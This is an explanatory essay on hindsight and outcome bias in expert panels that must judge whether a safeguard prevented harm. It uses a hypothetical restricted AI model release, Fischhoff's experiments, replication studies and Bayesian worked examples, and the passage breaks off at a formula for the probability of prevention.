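# Hindsight and outcome bias when experts judge what would have happened

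## What a panel is asked when it judges whether harm was prevented

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that the result was easier to predict than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker could know at the time. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias in experiments since the 1970s and outcome bias since the 1980s. Both can affect anyone who reviews past events, but they are a particular problem for expert panels that must judge whether a warning or safeguard prevented harm. Such a panel knows what happened but has to estimate what would have happened without the warning or safeguard, which nobody observed.

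In a hypothetical case, a company develops a new AI model and finds in its own tests that the model is very good at discovering flaws in software. The company warns publicly that attackers could use the model against hospitals, banks or power grids, and for one year it gives access only to a small group of vetted customers. The year passes without a major attack. Some customers complain that the restriction needlessly cost them business, while some security specialists believe it allowed time for repairs. The government then asks a panel of experts whether the restriction prevented a major attack.

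### Three questions inside one request

A panelist who replies "probably yes" or "probably not" could be answering any of the following questions:

- Question A: How likely was a major attack if the company did not restrict the release, judged on what people knew at the time?
- Question B: Was the restriction a good decision, judged on what people knew at the time?
- Question C: Given that the company did restrict the release and that no major attack came, how likely is it that the restriction prevented one?

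The answer to question A is the risk without the response, where "response" means whatever people did about the warning. The answer to question C is the probability of prevention.

Statisticians draw similar distinctions. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the example of Juanita, who is taking or considering the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Estimating how likely she is to develop diabetes on the drug is forecasting. Deciding whether to take it requires two forecasts, one with the drug and one without. If she has taken it and developed diabetes, determining whether the drug was the reason is attribution. The panel's question A is one of the two forecasts the company needed for its decision, question B concerns the decision itself, and question C is one of attribution. Dawid and Musio consider attribution harder to make sense of than the others because no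 unknown event remains to be estimated. Juanita knows that she took the drug and that she has diabetes, but not whether the drug caused the diabetes. The panel likewise knows that the company restricted the model and that the year was quiet, but not whether the restriction was the reason.

The answers to the three questions can easily differ. If everyone who considered it beforehand thought a major attack unlikely, the restriction could still have been a good decision, just as it is sensible to insure a house that you don't expect to burn down. If an attack was quite likely but attackers could get an equally capable model from another company, the restriction burdened customers and protected nobody. In that case the answer to question A is high, but the restriction does poorly on question B. The answer to question C is also low, because a restriction that made no difference to the attackers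 cannot be why they did not attack.

Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual case. The court would consider the first claim only for the highest dose, and it held that the two women whose cases it examined closely could not establish the second. The panel could likewise accept that models of this type can help attackers, and even that restricting them generally reduces the number of attacks, but still find little reason to say that this restriction stopped an attack in this particular year.

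### What "without the restriction" means

Question C involves a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different. Courts regularly deal with counterfactuals. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023), a statistical paper, gives the example of a man who develops myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a vaccination. A court would usually apply the "but for" test, under which the vaccination caused the illness if he would not have become ill without it. The panel has to apply the same test to something that did not occur. Climate researchers use a related concept. In *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017), the "probability of necessary causation" is the chance that an event would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. The probability of prevention has the same form, with the quiet year as the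 event and the restriction as the supposed cause.

The phrase "without the restriction" is ambiguous because it can refer to several different comparison worlds. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that a counterfactual question becomes precise only when that world is fully specified. The company might have released the model to everyone on the planned date, waited a month and then released it, or released it at once with stronger filters against misuse. The answer also depends on whether the company would still have issued its warning. If banks and hospitals repaired their software because they had read the warning, those repairs remain in a world where only the restriction is missing, but not in one where the company also kept silent. Two panelists may therefore agree about the attackers, the model and the state of the banks' software, yet one may put the probability of prevention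 much higher than the other because they imagined different alternatives. A panel can avoid this kind of disagreement by writing the alternative down before anyone gives a probability.

The panelists also need to settle in advance how much damage counts as a "major attack." Otherwise, they may be tempted to set the threshold at a level the year's actual incidents did not reach.

### Where each bias enters

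A foresight judgment is a probability given by someone who does not know how things turned out, while a hindsight judgment is one given for the same past situation by someone who does. The difference depends on what the person knows, not on when they speak. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 psychology paper that began much of this research, observes that past and future events can be equally inscrutable to someone who does not know the outcome. Someone who had gone the whole year without news could still give a foresight judgment about the attack.

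Knowing an outcome can make people judge it to have been more likely or more foreseeable. Hindsight bias is the unjustified part of that shift. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama won in November, the voter concludes that the chance in August must have been at least 80%. A shift is not a bias if it reflects something real that the outcome taught people about the earlier situation.

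This bias affects the answer to question A. People usually discuss it in connection with disasters, where reviewers find it hard to believe that anyone could have missed the signs. But the panel knows that the year passed without a major attack, so panelists will tend to conclude that an attack was never very likely. The company's test results will seem less alarming than they did when they were new, and any reason for calm that somebody mentioned at the time will seem to have been the important one. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that the panelists would mostly not notice this happening.

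Outcome bias enters with question B. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguish it from hindsight bias. In hindsight bias, knowing the result changes how probable a person thinks it was, which can then change the person's opinion of the decision. In outcome bias, the result changes that opinion directly, even if the probability is fixed and everyone accepts it. So the panelists might agree on how likely an attack had been and still think better or worse of the company because of how the year went. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who compared a decision to a bet, which should be judged by the stakes and the odds.

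It is harder to say which way outcome bias would push this panel. A year without a major attack is a good result, so people who judge by results should think well of the restriction. But a panelist might just as well conclude that the company gave up business and got nothing in return. Which view a panelist takes will depend partly on whom the panel has been listening to.

Question C is open to both biases. Panelists who have come to believe that an attack was never likely will find little for the restriction to have prevented, which is hindsight bias carried over from question A. Panelists who have come to see the restriction as a success because the year went well may credit it with the quiet, which is outcome bias carried over from question B. The two biases then push the verdict in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, and a verdict in the middle may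 only mean that the panel made two errors of similar size. Question C also differs from the others because the outcome is part of the question. Panelists can ignore the quiet year when they answer A and B, but to answer C they have to decide how much it tells them.

The rule that a reviewer should set the outcome aside also appears in law. Roese and Vohs note that in many countries a court may judge a defendant only on what the defendant could reasonably have known when acting. They add that knowledge gained afterwards is useful for present actions and future plans, but misleading for assessing the skill of someone who did not have it. If the government also wants to know whether the company should restrict its next model, the panel should use everything learned during the year, but it should not use those lessons to judge whether the company acted well the last time.

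### Why nobody can correct the answer

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience produces expertise only if it comes with immediate and accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) similarly ties the likely quality of an intuitive judgment to how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but the panelists can never check their answer, because they are judging what would have happened that year if the company had released the model freely, which it did not do.

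The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. We cannot observe the result with a treatment and the result without it for the same case at the same time. A pupil who spends a year in a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year in the standard one. Holland admits that the problem seems to vanish in simple situations. If I flick a light switch and the lamp goes on, I am confident that it would have stayed dark otherwise. But I am assuming that the lamp doesn't turn on by itself, and if it had been going on and off by itself all evening, I would no longer be sure.

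Holland describes two general ways round the problem, and both are of limited use to the panel. One is to assume that the case would have behaved as it did on an earlier occasion, as with the lamp. But attackers, their tools and the software they attack change from year to year, so last year is a doubtful guide to this one. The other is to compare many cases that had the treatment with many that did not, which gives an average effect. The panel would need many comparable models, some restricted and some not, and the average still would not show what effect the restriction had in the case it is judging. Holland stresses that both methods depend on untestable assumptions. Climate researchers can't observe a world without the supposed cause either, so *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* uses computer simulations of one. A panel on AI misuse could try something similar, though it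 would have to model the intentions of people who hide them.

Almost any probability assigned to a single event is impossible to refute. Fischhoff asks who could prove somebody wrong for claiming that there was no chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s, or a 7% chance, or a 98.6% chance. Only the claim that war was certain is plainly mistaken. Similarly, one panelist could say that the restriction almost surely prevented an attack and another that it almost surely did not, and both could go their whole careers without encountering a fact that contradicts them, so any bias in their judgments would remain in the record.

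The missing comparison also explains why a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Harm that follows an ignored warning shows everyone that the warning was right, but if people act on the warning and the harm does not happen, the result looks the same as if there had never been a danger. Reviewers seldom go back to check, since, as Baron and Hershey remark, we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well.

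The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a well-known example. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts feared widespread failures when 1999 ended. Organizations spent years on repairs, and the date passed with few major disruptions. The final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), is subtitled "Crisis Averted". Slate's *was y2k a waste* reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, told the Senate that the country would have had very significant problems without the effort, while television commentators had already concluded that the public had been duped. Bennett had met a similar reaction in the last months of 1999. In a speech available on govinfo, the US government's archive of official documents, he recalled telling audiences then that there would be no Y2K problem in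 the United States, and having people quote his earlier, much gloomier speeches back at him. He answered that he had based the early predictions on the information then available.

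## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of its probability

Senator Bennett's critics could compare his remarks of late 1999 with his earlier speeches, but a panelist who first thinks about the risk of an attack after the quiet year is over has no earlier opinion to compare. In his 1975 experiments, Fischhoff avoided this problem by comparing groups of people. He gave several groups the same account of a past situation and told some of the groups how it had ended. People were assigned to groups at random, so any consistent difference between the probabilities the groups gave had to come from knowing the ending.

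### Fischhoff's three experiments

One of the accounts, about 150 words from a history book, described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Participants read that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were brave and fought on terrain that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. The account stopped before the war ended. Participants then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement and a stalemate with one.

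One group read only this account. Four other groups each read it with an extra sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. The British actually won, so three of those groups read a false ending. If everyone had read the true ending, the extra sentence could merely have helped readers see that the facts in the account pointed towards it. Using false endings rules out this explanation, because the same facts can't point towards all four outcomes.

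These are the average answers of 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, 20 in each group:

| Outcome | Probability given by students who heard no ending | Probability given by students who heard that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

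Fischhoff used the same procedure with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases, and he ran the Gurkha and Atlanta accounts twice with different students. This gave him 24 outcomes to compare. For all 24, people told that the outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than people who were not told what happened. The differences ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Psychology students with at least a year of statistics showed much the same pattern as students with none.

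He used the name "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. The word "creeping" fits because only about 2% of participants who heard an ending gave it a probability of 100%, and most still thought things could have gone differently.

The shift can also be expressed in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hearing an outcome multiplied its odds by 1.96 on average. If uninformed readers put an outcome at 20%, its odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.49, or a probability of about 33%. The same multiplier raises 40% to about 57%. The multipliers ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and tended to be larger for outcomes that uninformed readers had considered unlikely. A quiet year is seldom surprising, so the multiplier for the panel in the AI example may be near the lower end of that range.

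People who heard different endings also disagreed about which facts had mattered. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who heard that the British had won gave the fact that the officers learned caution late an average of 5.78, compared with 4.11 from students who heard that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from students who heard no ending. The remark that the campaign "was not glorious" averaged 5.89 among students who heard that the Gurkhas had won and 4.61 among those who heard that the British had. A few facts seemed important to everyone, such as the British governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas once and for all.

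This makes the bias hard to detect from the reasons people give. Every reason refers to a fact in the account, and in a later experiment participants who knew an ending offered more reasons than those who did not. A panel can therefore argue its verdict well, citing the file throughout, and still get much of its confidence from knowing the ending.

The first experiment alone does not prove that anyone made a mistake, since an outcome can teach people something about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff acknowledges this, which is why the other two experiments are important. In the second, he told 80 students an ending for each account and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their probabilities for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points above those of uninformed students, close to the 10.8 points in the first experiment. The probability rose in 13 of 16 cases,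 and two of the three exceptions came from the Gurkha account, which Fischhoff attributes to sampling error. Ratings of relevance again depended on the ending. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory believed they would have recognized the importance of the officers' caution anyway.

In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. The students were no better at imagining other people's ignorance than at imagining their own. Reviewers face a similar task when they ask how a danger must have looked to the people responsible.

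### Remembered forecasts

Unlike these students, the people Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied had made forecasts before they knew the outcome. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them how likely various events were, for example that Nixon would meet Chairman Mao, visit Lenin's tomb or announce that the trips had been successful. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their figures as best they could, and to say which of the events they thought had happened. Fischhoff reports that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

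This made their record as forecasters look better. In their original answers, they had been too sure about what would not happen, and many events they had called extremely unlikely or impossible happened. In the answers they remembered giving, almost nothing with a low probability had happened. People who had been surprised several times now remembered hardly any surprises, so they lost the evidence that might have made them less confident the next time.

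For the panel, this is mainly a problem with witnesses. An engineer who says she never expected an attack may be sincere and still misremember what she thought before the release. A message she sent that week would be better evidence than her testimony.

People can also remember how their opinion changed but misremember when it changed. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which participants followed a sequence of events and repeatedly estimated how likely a particular ending was. Once they knew the ending, they tried to reproduce their earlier estimates. They remembered the pattern well, including how steeply their confidence had risen, but they placed each rise earlier than it had happened. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, mention a similar result with pictures that start out blurred and slowly become sharp. Once people know what a picture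 shows, they think they recognized it sooner than they or others did. For the same reason, an inquiry into when a company "must have known" about a danger is likely to choose too early a date.

### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the usual size of the effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.17, which they called small. Here r is a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42), where d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by how much individual answers typically vary.

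The two results are similar, since an r of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 for two groups of equal size. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who does not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowledge made no difference. This is a modest effect on any single person. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimate that at most 7% to 27% of people, and possibly none, might decide differently because of the bias, depending on how familiar they are with the task and what they learn about the outcome. On a panel of ten, 27% is two or three members, which is enough to reverse a close vote.

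Both averages include studies with almanac questions, such as the height of a famous building, and both teams found larger effects in those studies. Guilbault and colleagues compared almanac questions directly with real-world events and case histories, which are more like what a panel judges, and found smaller effects for the events and case histories. They also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, and panels hardly ever review neutral outcomes. For both reasons, 0.39 is probably somewhat high for a panel. It may also be high because 83 of the 95 studies had been published, and journals have tended to prefer studies that find an effect.

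The more recent replications are divided. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated two of the classic experiments. Both results are listed in an online atlas of replications run by FORRT, an organization that promotes open research. The first original was the second experiment in Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, and the atlas lists an effect of d = 0.60 for the new version, with 890 participants. The other was an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in which people read descriptions of scientific studies. Those who saw the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to come out the same way again, than people who had to imagine those results. For this replication, the atlas lists an effect of d = 0.40, with 608 participants.

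FORRT also lists two failures to replicate Fischhoff, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). In *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda and colleagues repeated his second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no difference between the judgments of people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and no relationship between the bias and depressive symptoms. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was d = 0.12. They conclude that the replicability of the original experiment is low.

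There may be only one failed replication, because Pinto may have used the same data as Seda and colleagues. Both studies added depressive symptoms to a replication of Fischhoff, and Pinto reports the result in almost the same sentence as Seda and colleagues' abstract. Neither FORRT nor the abstract confirms that the data are the same.

The Brazilian study may have found so little because its sample was too small. If the researchers spread 431 people evenly over one uninformed group and four informed ones, each group had fewer than ninety members, and a comparison of two such groups would miss an effect of average size more than a quarter of the time. That would explain a few missed comparisons, but not a pooled estimate as low as 0.12. However, the interval around that estimate reaches up to 0.37, close to the average that Guilbault and colleagues found. (The abstract gives its lower end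 as 0.07, which may be a misprint, since the interval is not centered on the estimate.) Seda and colleagues point out that their outcomes were emotionally neutral, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because neutral outcomes produced larger effects in the meta-analysis. It is also possible that many Brazilian readers saw no particular reason why a colonial war in Nepal should have ended one way or the other, and some experiments suggest that the bias depends on such reasons. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

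Researchers also disagree about how general the bias is. According to the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, researchers have found it in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. Hartmut Blank has published on the bias for more than twenty years. In a 2026 paper that Rubin quotes in a post about preregistration, Blank and colleagues studied how expected scientists found the results on their own conference posters. They also reexamined the literature and concluded that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

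The evidence supports a moderate average effect that varies a good deal with the material and sometimes does not appear. No panel should assume that its members are free of it, but it would also be wrong to correct a panel's answer by subtracting a figure taken from these studies, say ten points.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

The variation arises partly because researchers have used "hindsight bias" to mean several things. Roese and Vohs, building on work by Blank and others, distinguish three. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event was bound to occur given the circumstances ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the event, or did ("I knew it would happen").

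The AI panel could run into all three forms of hindsight bias. Memory distortion affects witnesses and any panelist who took a position before the company released its model. Inevitability affects question A, how likely an attack was without the restriction. A panelist's sense of how foreseeable the outcome was will affect question B, whether the restriction was a good decision, because the answer depends on what the company could have foreseen.

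A person can hold one of these beliefs without another. Someone may think that a pandemic was inevitable in a world of international travel but that they personally could never have seen it coming. Self-interest is one reason. According to Roese and Vohs, people who had some control over a bad result, such as a setback at work, tend to say that nobody could have foreseen it, which relieves them of blame. Bystanders, such as supporters of a losing candidate, tend to say that they knew it all along, which makes them look perceptive. A former manager of the AI company and an outside critic could therefore give opposite accounts of how foreseeable a problem was, and the panel would learn little from either about what the evidence looked like at the time.

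Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, measured hindsight bias in three ways during the pandemic. Between June and September 2020, they asked people in Canada and the United States to estimate how many COVID-19 cases and deaths six countries would have two months later and a year later, and to rate how foreseeable and how inevitable the pandemic had been. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed the participants the current counts, asked them to recall their earlier estimates, and had them rate foreseeability and inevitability again.

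Among the 175 people in the analysis, recalled estimates were closer to the true counts than the original estimates had been (an effect of 0.60 on a measure similar to d, for repeated answers by the same people). Average ratings of foreseeability rose only slightly, from −1.21 to −1.04 on a scale from −3.5 to +3.5, so people still thought the pandemic hard to foresee. Ratings of inevitability did not change. People whose memories shifted more were not noticeably more inclined to change their ratings of foreseeability or inevitability.

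In a second experiment with 754 people, some participants saw the current counts and tried to imagine what an equally smart person of their age would have estimated two months earlier. Their answers were closer to the truth than the estimates people had actually made then (d = 0.47). Their foreseeability ratings were no higher than the earlier group's, and their inevitability ratings were higher in the United States but not in Canada.

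The study's weaknesses mostly affect the comparison of the three parts. The pandemic had already begun when participants first rated its foreseeability, so they all knew it had happened, which left little room for their ratings to shift. Because of a programming error, participants saw the true counts for every item, so Giroux and colleagues could not check how recall drifts when people get no answer. The scales for foreseeability and inevitability were also rather unreliable, and two unreliable measures will seldom correlate strongly even if the things they measure are related. The shift in the estimates is the firmer finding, and the flat ratings do not show that participants were unbiased. A panel that only asks its members whether the attack was "foreseeable" could miss a bias that would appear in their numerical estimates.

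### Why the outcome has this effect

Fischhoff argues that as soon as people hear an outcome, they fit it into what they already know to make a coherent whole. Facts that lead to the outcome then seem more important, other facts seem less so, and it becomes hard to imagine things going differently. He compares this to solving a maze backwards, which can hide where somebody starting at the entrance might have got lost. Because making sense of an outcome takes no noticeable effort, people do not realize that their view has changed. That would explain why his participants failed when they tried to ignore the outcome.

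Later experiments support this account, because they show that the bias depends on whether people can explain the outcome. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe a study by Yopchick and Kim, whose participants read about an invented battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some participants learned who had won and one more fact, which was either relevant, such as that the Hutu troops were better disciplined, or irrelevant, such as that the Hutu had opened the battle by marching west. They then estimated what someone who did not know the winner would expect. Knowing that the Hutu had won raised the estimate only if participants had also read the relevant fact. When they read that the Hutu were better disciplined but the Tutsi had won, the effect reversed, and they thought an uninformed person would have expected the Hutu to win.

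People who cannot explain an ending may feel that nobody could have expected it. If they do find an explanation, a surprising ending can produce even more bias than an ordinary one, as Roese and Vohs conclude from several studies. Presentation also affects the bias. In an experiment that Roese ran with other colleagues, people who saw a computer animation of a traffic accident showed more than twice as much bias as people who got the same information as text and a diagram. A panel that starts with a smooth video reconstruction of events, or with a briefing that already explains why no attack came, therefore gets an explanation before it has considered any others.

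Anchoring is a rival explanation, which Fischhoff also considered. A person who hears that something happened may start from 100%, the most obvious figure, and move down until the answer seems reasonable, stopping too soon. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 meters high, learns that it is 324 meters, and later remembers the guess as 200. But Yopchick and Kim found that the shift depended on whether people could explain the outcome, which anchoring alone does not explain. Anchoring seems more plausible for almanac questions, where there is little to explain. Some psychologists combine the two ideas in a model called SARA ("selective activation and reconstructive anchoring"), in which the correct answer changes which memories come to mind, and people reconstruct their original guess from those memories.

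Other researchers think that "bias" is the wrong word for much of this, because the shift comes from learning. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) asked people to estimate the populations of countries. After learning some true values, people remembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. This happened even for countries whose true values they had not seen, as long as they had seen values for others. They also became better at estimating the populations of new countries. A later replication with 300 people produced the same results for the sugar content of foods, a more familiar subject for most people. People seem to have improved their general sense of how large such numbers are, and then used it to reconstruct their earlier estimates.

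This is good evidence that the bias can be a side effect of something useful. That usefulness does not make the reconstructed estimate a more accurate record of the earlier one, and a panel judging the company's decision needs an accurate record. The panel has also seen only one year with one model, which gives it less to learn from than someone who sees the populations of twenty countries and gets twenty pieces of information about the same kind of thing. How much a single outcome should change anyone's opinion is a separate question, which depends on how probable that outcome would have been under each explanation.

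Memory research may also help to explain conflicting results about how hindsight bias changes over time. Hell and colleagues proposed that the original answer and the correct answer both remain in memory and that the stronger one determines what people recall. Consistent with this, Bernstein and colleagues report that people who tried to recall their original answer a week after learning the correct one showed less bias than people who tried immediately. Roese and Vohs, however, cite studies of public events, such as the verdict in the O. J. Simpson trial, in which the bias grew over time. The most likely explanation is that people soon forget a fact like the height of a tower but remember a famous verdict, while their memory of what they thought beforehand fades in both cases. A panel that meets a year after the events would resemble the people in the studies of public events, because its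 members would be reminded of the outcome every time they opened the file.

None of these explanations accounts for all of hindsight bias. Blank, Musch and Pohl suspect that simpler memory processes distort recall, while more elaborate reasoning about causes distorts judgments of probability. For panels, the reasoning is the more serious problem. They can consult documents instead of relying on memory, but they have to explain what happened because the government has asked them to find causes.

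### Whether expertise protects

Most participants in the experiments described here were students or members of the public with no special knowledge of the subject, and the evidence on whether experts are less biased is mixed. According to Roese and Vohs, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that expertise was associated with a smaller bias, whereas Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship.

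Roese and Vohs consider an experiment with baseball players particularly well designed. Expert and novice players swung real bats at a simulated ball on a large screen. Before each swing, they marked on a picture of the field where they thought the ball would land. An animation then showed them where it had supposedly gone, and they tried to mark their original prediction again. Over dozens of attempts, the experts' recalled predictions moved less towards the result than the novices' did.

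There are good reasons why experts might do better at this. Their forecasts are more accurate, so knowing the outcome has less room to shift them, and they may remember their forecasts better. But the experiment tested only memory, and only for a skill in which feedback comes within seconds. Experts could do worse at judging whether an event was foreseeable. Musch and Wagner, whose argument Roese and Vohs discuss, suggest that experts' knowledge makes it easy for them to explain an event, and that they may mistake this ease for a sign that the event was predictable. Roese and Vohs therefore hypothesize that expertise reduces the distortion of memory but increases people's belief that they could have foreseen the event. The evidence they review doesn't test this directly.

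Among experts, hindsight bias depends largely on the feedback that Larrick and Feiler consider necessary for expertise. Chess players, insurers and weather forecasters get it regularly, while judges, stockbrokers, political experts and clinical psychologists get less feedback, and it is less clear. Financial professionals also show hindsight bias, which suggests that working with uncertain forecasts every day does not remove it. In one study, investment bankers who showed more of the bias also earned less, though this is only a correlation.

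Specialists in AI misuse are more like the political experts than the weather forecasters. A specialist who tests software for flaws gets quick, clear feedback on whether a particular attack works and may judge that very well, but has had almost no feedback on whether criminals would have used a certain model in a certain year. The panel needs such specialists because they know about the model and the attackers, but that knowledge will also help them explain the quiet year faster than anyone else. The experiments give no reason to think they will notice when the explanation has begun to affect their probability estimates.

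## When the outcome should change the answer

A panelist may have good reason to change their answer after learning the outcome, so measuring a panel's bias requires knowing how much its answer should have changed.

Fischhoff raised this problem in his 1975 paper with an imaginary judge who has already seen four wars indistinguishable from the one between the British and the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas won two of them, so the judge gives them a 50% chance of winning the next such war. If they win it, the judge can properly raise that estimate, and may also learn something about the causes, such as that the climate really did wear the British down.

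The size of the rise depends on how much the judge has already seen. Suppose the judge began by treating every Gurkha win rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k victories in n wars, the chance of another victory is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule. Two victories in four wars give 3/6, or 50%, and three in five give 4/7, or about 57%. If the judge had seen ten victories in twenty wars, one more would raise the figure only from 50% to about 52%.

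Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) make the same point in *I Knew It Would Happen*, their report on the Nixon forecasts, using an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two red and two blue. The fifth ball is blue. The probability of blue was 50% before the fifth draw and should be higher afterwards.

But 50% was the right answer on the evidence of four draws, and it is still the right answer if the question is what a sensible person should have said before the fifth. Question A asks for this kind of number. The higher figure is the one to use when betting on the sixth draw, and planning for the next model needs the same kind of updated number.

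Fischhoff and Beyth add that checking whether a shift is justified requires a well-defined model of how the events come about. Such a model exists for the urn but seldom for real wars or diplomatic visits. This is partly why they studied whether people notice that their judgment has changed, since failing to notice is an error however large the change should have been.

### What a quiet year is worth

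The panel in the AI example has no series of identical cases, but it can state its assumptions as numbers and work out what follows. Suppose that, before the release, informed people would have put the probability that the threat was serious at 0.5. If it was serious, the chance of a major attack within the year was 0.40 without the restriction and 0.10 with it. If it was not serious, there would have been no major attack either way. These numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter.

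The risk without the response (question A) is then 0.5 × 0.40 = 20%. The risk with the restriction is 0.5 × 0.10 = 5%.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is the quiet year:

P(serious, given quiet) = P(serious) × P(quiet, given serious) ÷ P(quiet)

With the restriction in place, the chance of a quiet year is 0.90 if the threat is serious and 0.95 overall. A quiet year therefore lowers the probability that the threat was serious from 0.5 to 0.45/0.95 = 0.474. For another case of the same kind, the risk without a restriction is now 0.474 × 0.40, or 18.9%.

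Had the company released the model freely, a quiet year would have been much stronger evidence that the threat was not serious. The chance of a quiet year would have been only 0.60 if the threat was serious, and 0.80 overall. After a quiet year, the probability of a serious threat would have fallen to 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and the risk in a similar case to 15%.

| Chance of an attack under the safeguard, if the threat is serious | Probability that the threat was serious, after a quiet year | Risk for a like case with no safeguard |
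|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (the safeguard does nothing) | 37.5% | 15.0% |
| 0.20 | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| 0.10 (the panel's case) | 47.4% | 18.9% |
| 0 (the safeguard is perfect) | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The better a safeguard is, the less we can learn about the threat from a year without incidents. With a perfect safeguard, there would have been no incidents whether or not the threat was serious, so their absence should not change the estimate of the threat. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) applies the same test to trials, treating an outcome as relevant evidence to the extent that the facts one party alleges are more likely to produce it than the facts the other party alleges.

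An attack would have been far more informative than a quiet year. In this simple model, only a serious threat can produce an attack, so a single attack would have raised the risk for a similar unrestricted case from 20% to 40%. A panel can therefore be right to change its mind a good deal after a disaster, but it should hardly do so after a quiet year behind a decent safeguard.

A panel could easily lower its estimate too far, past 18.9%. The odds of a quiet year without the restriction were 4 to 1 before the outcome, and the justified revision multiplies them by about 1.07. The smallest multiplier in Fischhoff's first experiment was 1.2 and the average was 1.96, which would lower the panel's 20% to about 17% and 11%. The comparison is loose, because the panel hears about a year with the restriction and has to judge one without it, but even the smallest shift he measured would be too large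 here.

The updated figure carries over to the next model only if the two cases are similar. In *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper on estimating whether one event caused another, Tian and Pearl (2013) assume that the underlying conditions stay constant. They consider this reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for an economy, where people keep reacting to new events. The same concern applies to attackers, who also react.

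### The probability of prevention

Question C needs a different calculation because it concerns this particular year, not another like it. Tian and Pearl call the probability of prevention a "probability of necessity", which climate researchers also use.

Imagine 100 years in which the company is in exactly this position. Without the restriction, 20 of them would bring a major attack, and with it 5 would. If the restriction never causes an attack, those 5 are among the 20, which leaves 15 years in which it makes the difference. The panel knows that its own year was one of the 95 quiet ones, so the probability that the restriction prevented an attack is 15/95, or 15.8%. In general, if r0 is the risk without the response and r1 the risk with it,

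probability of prevention = (r0 − r1) ÷ (1 − r1)

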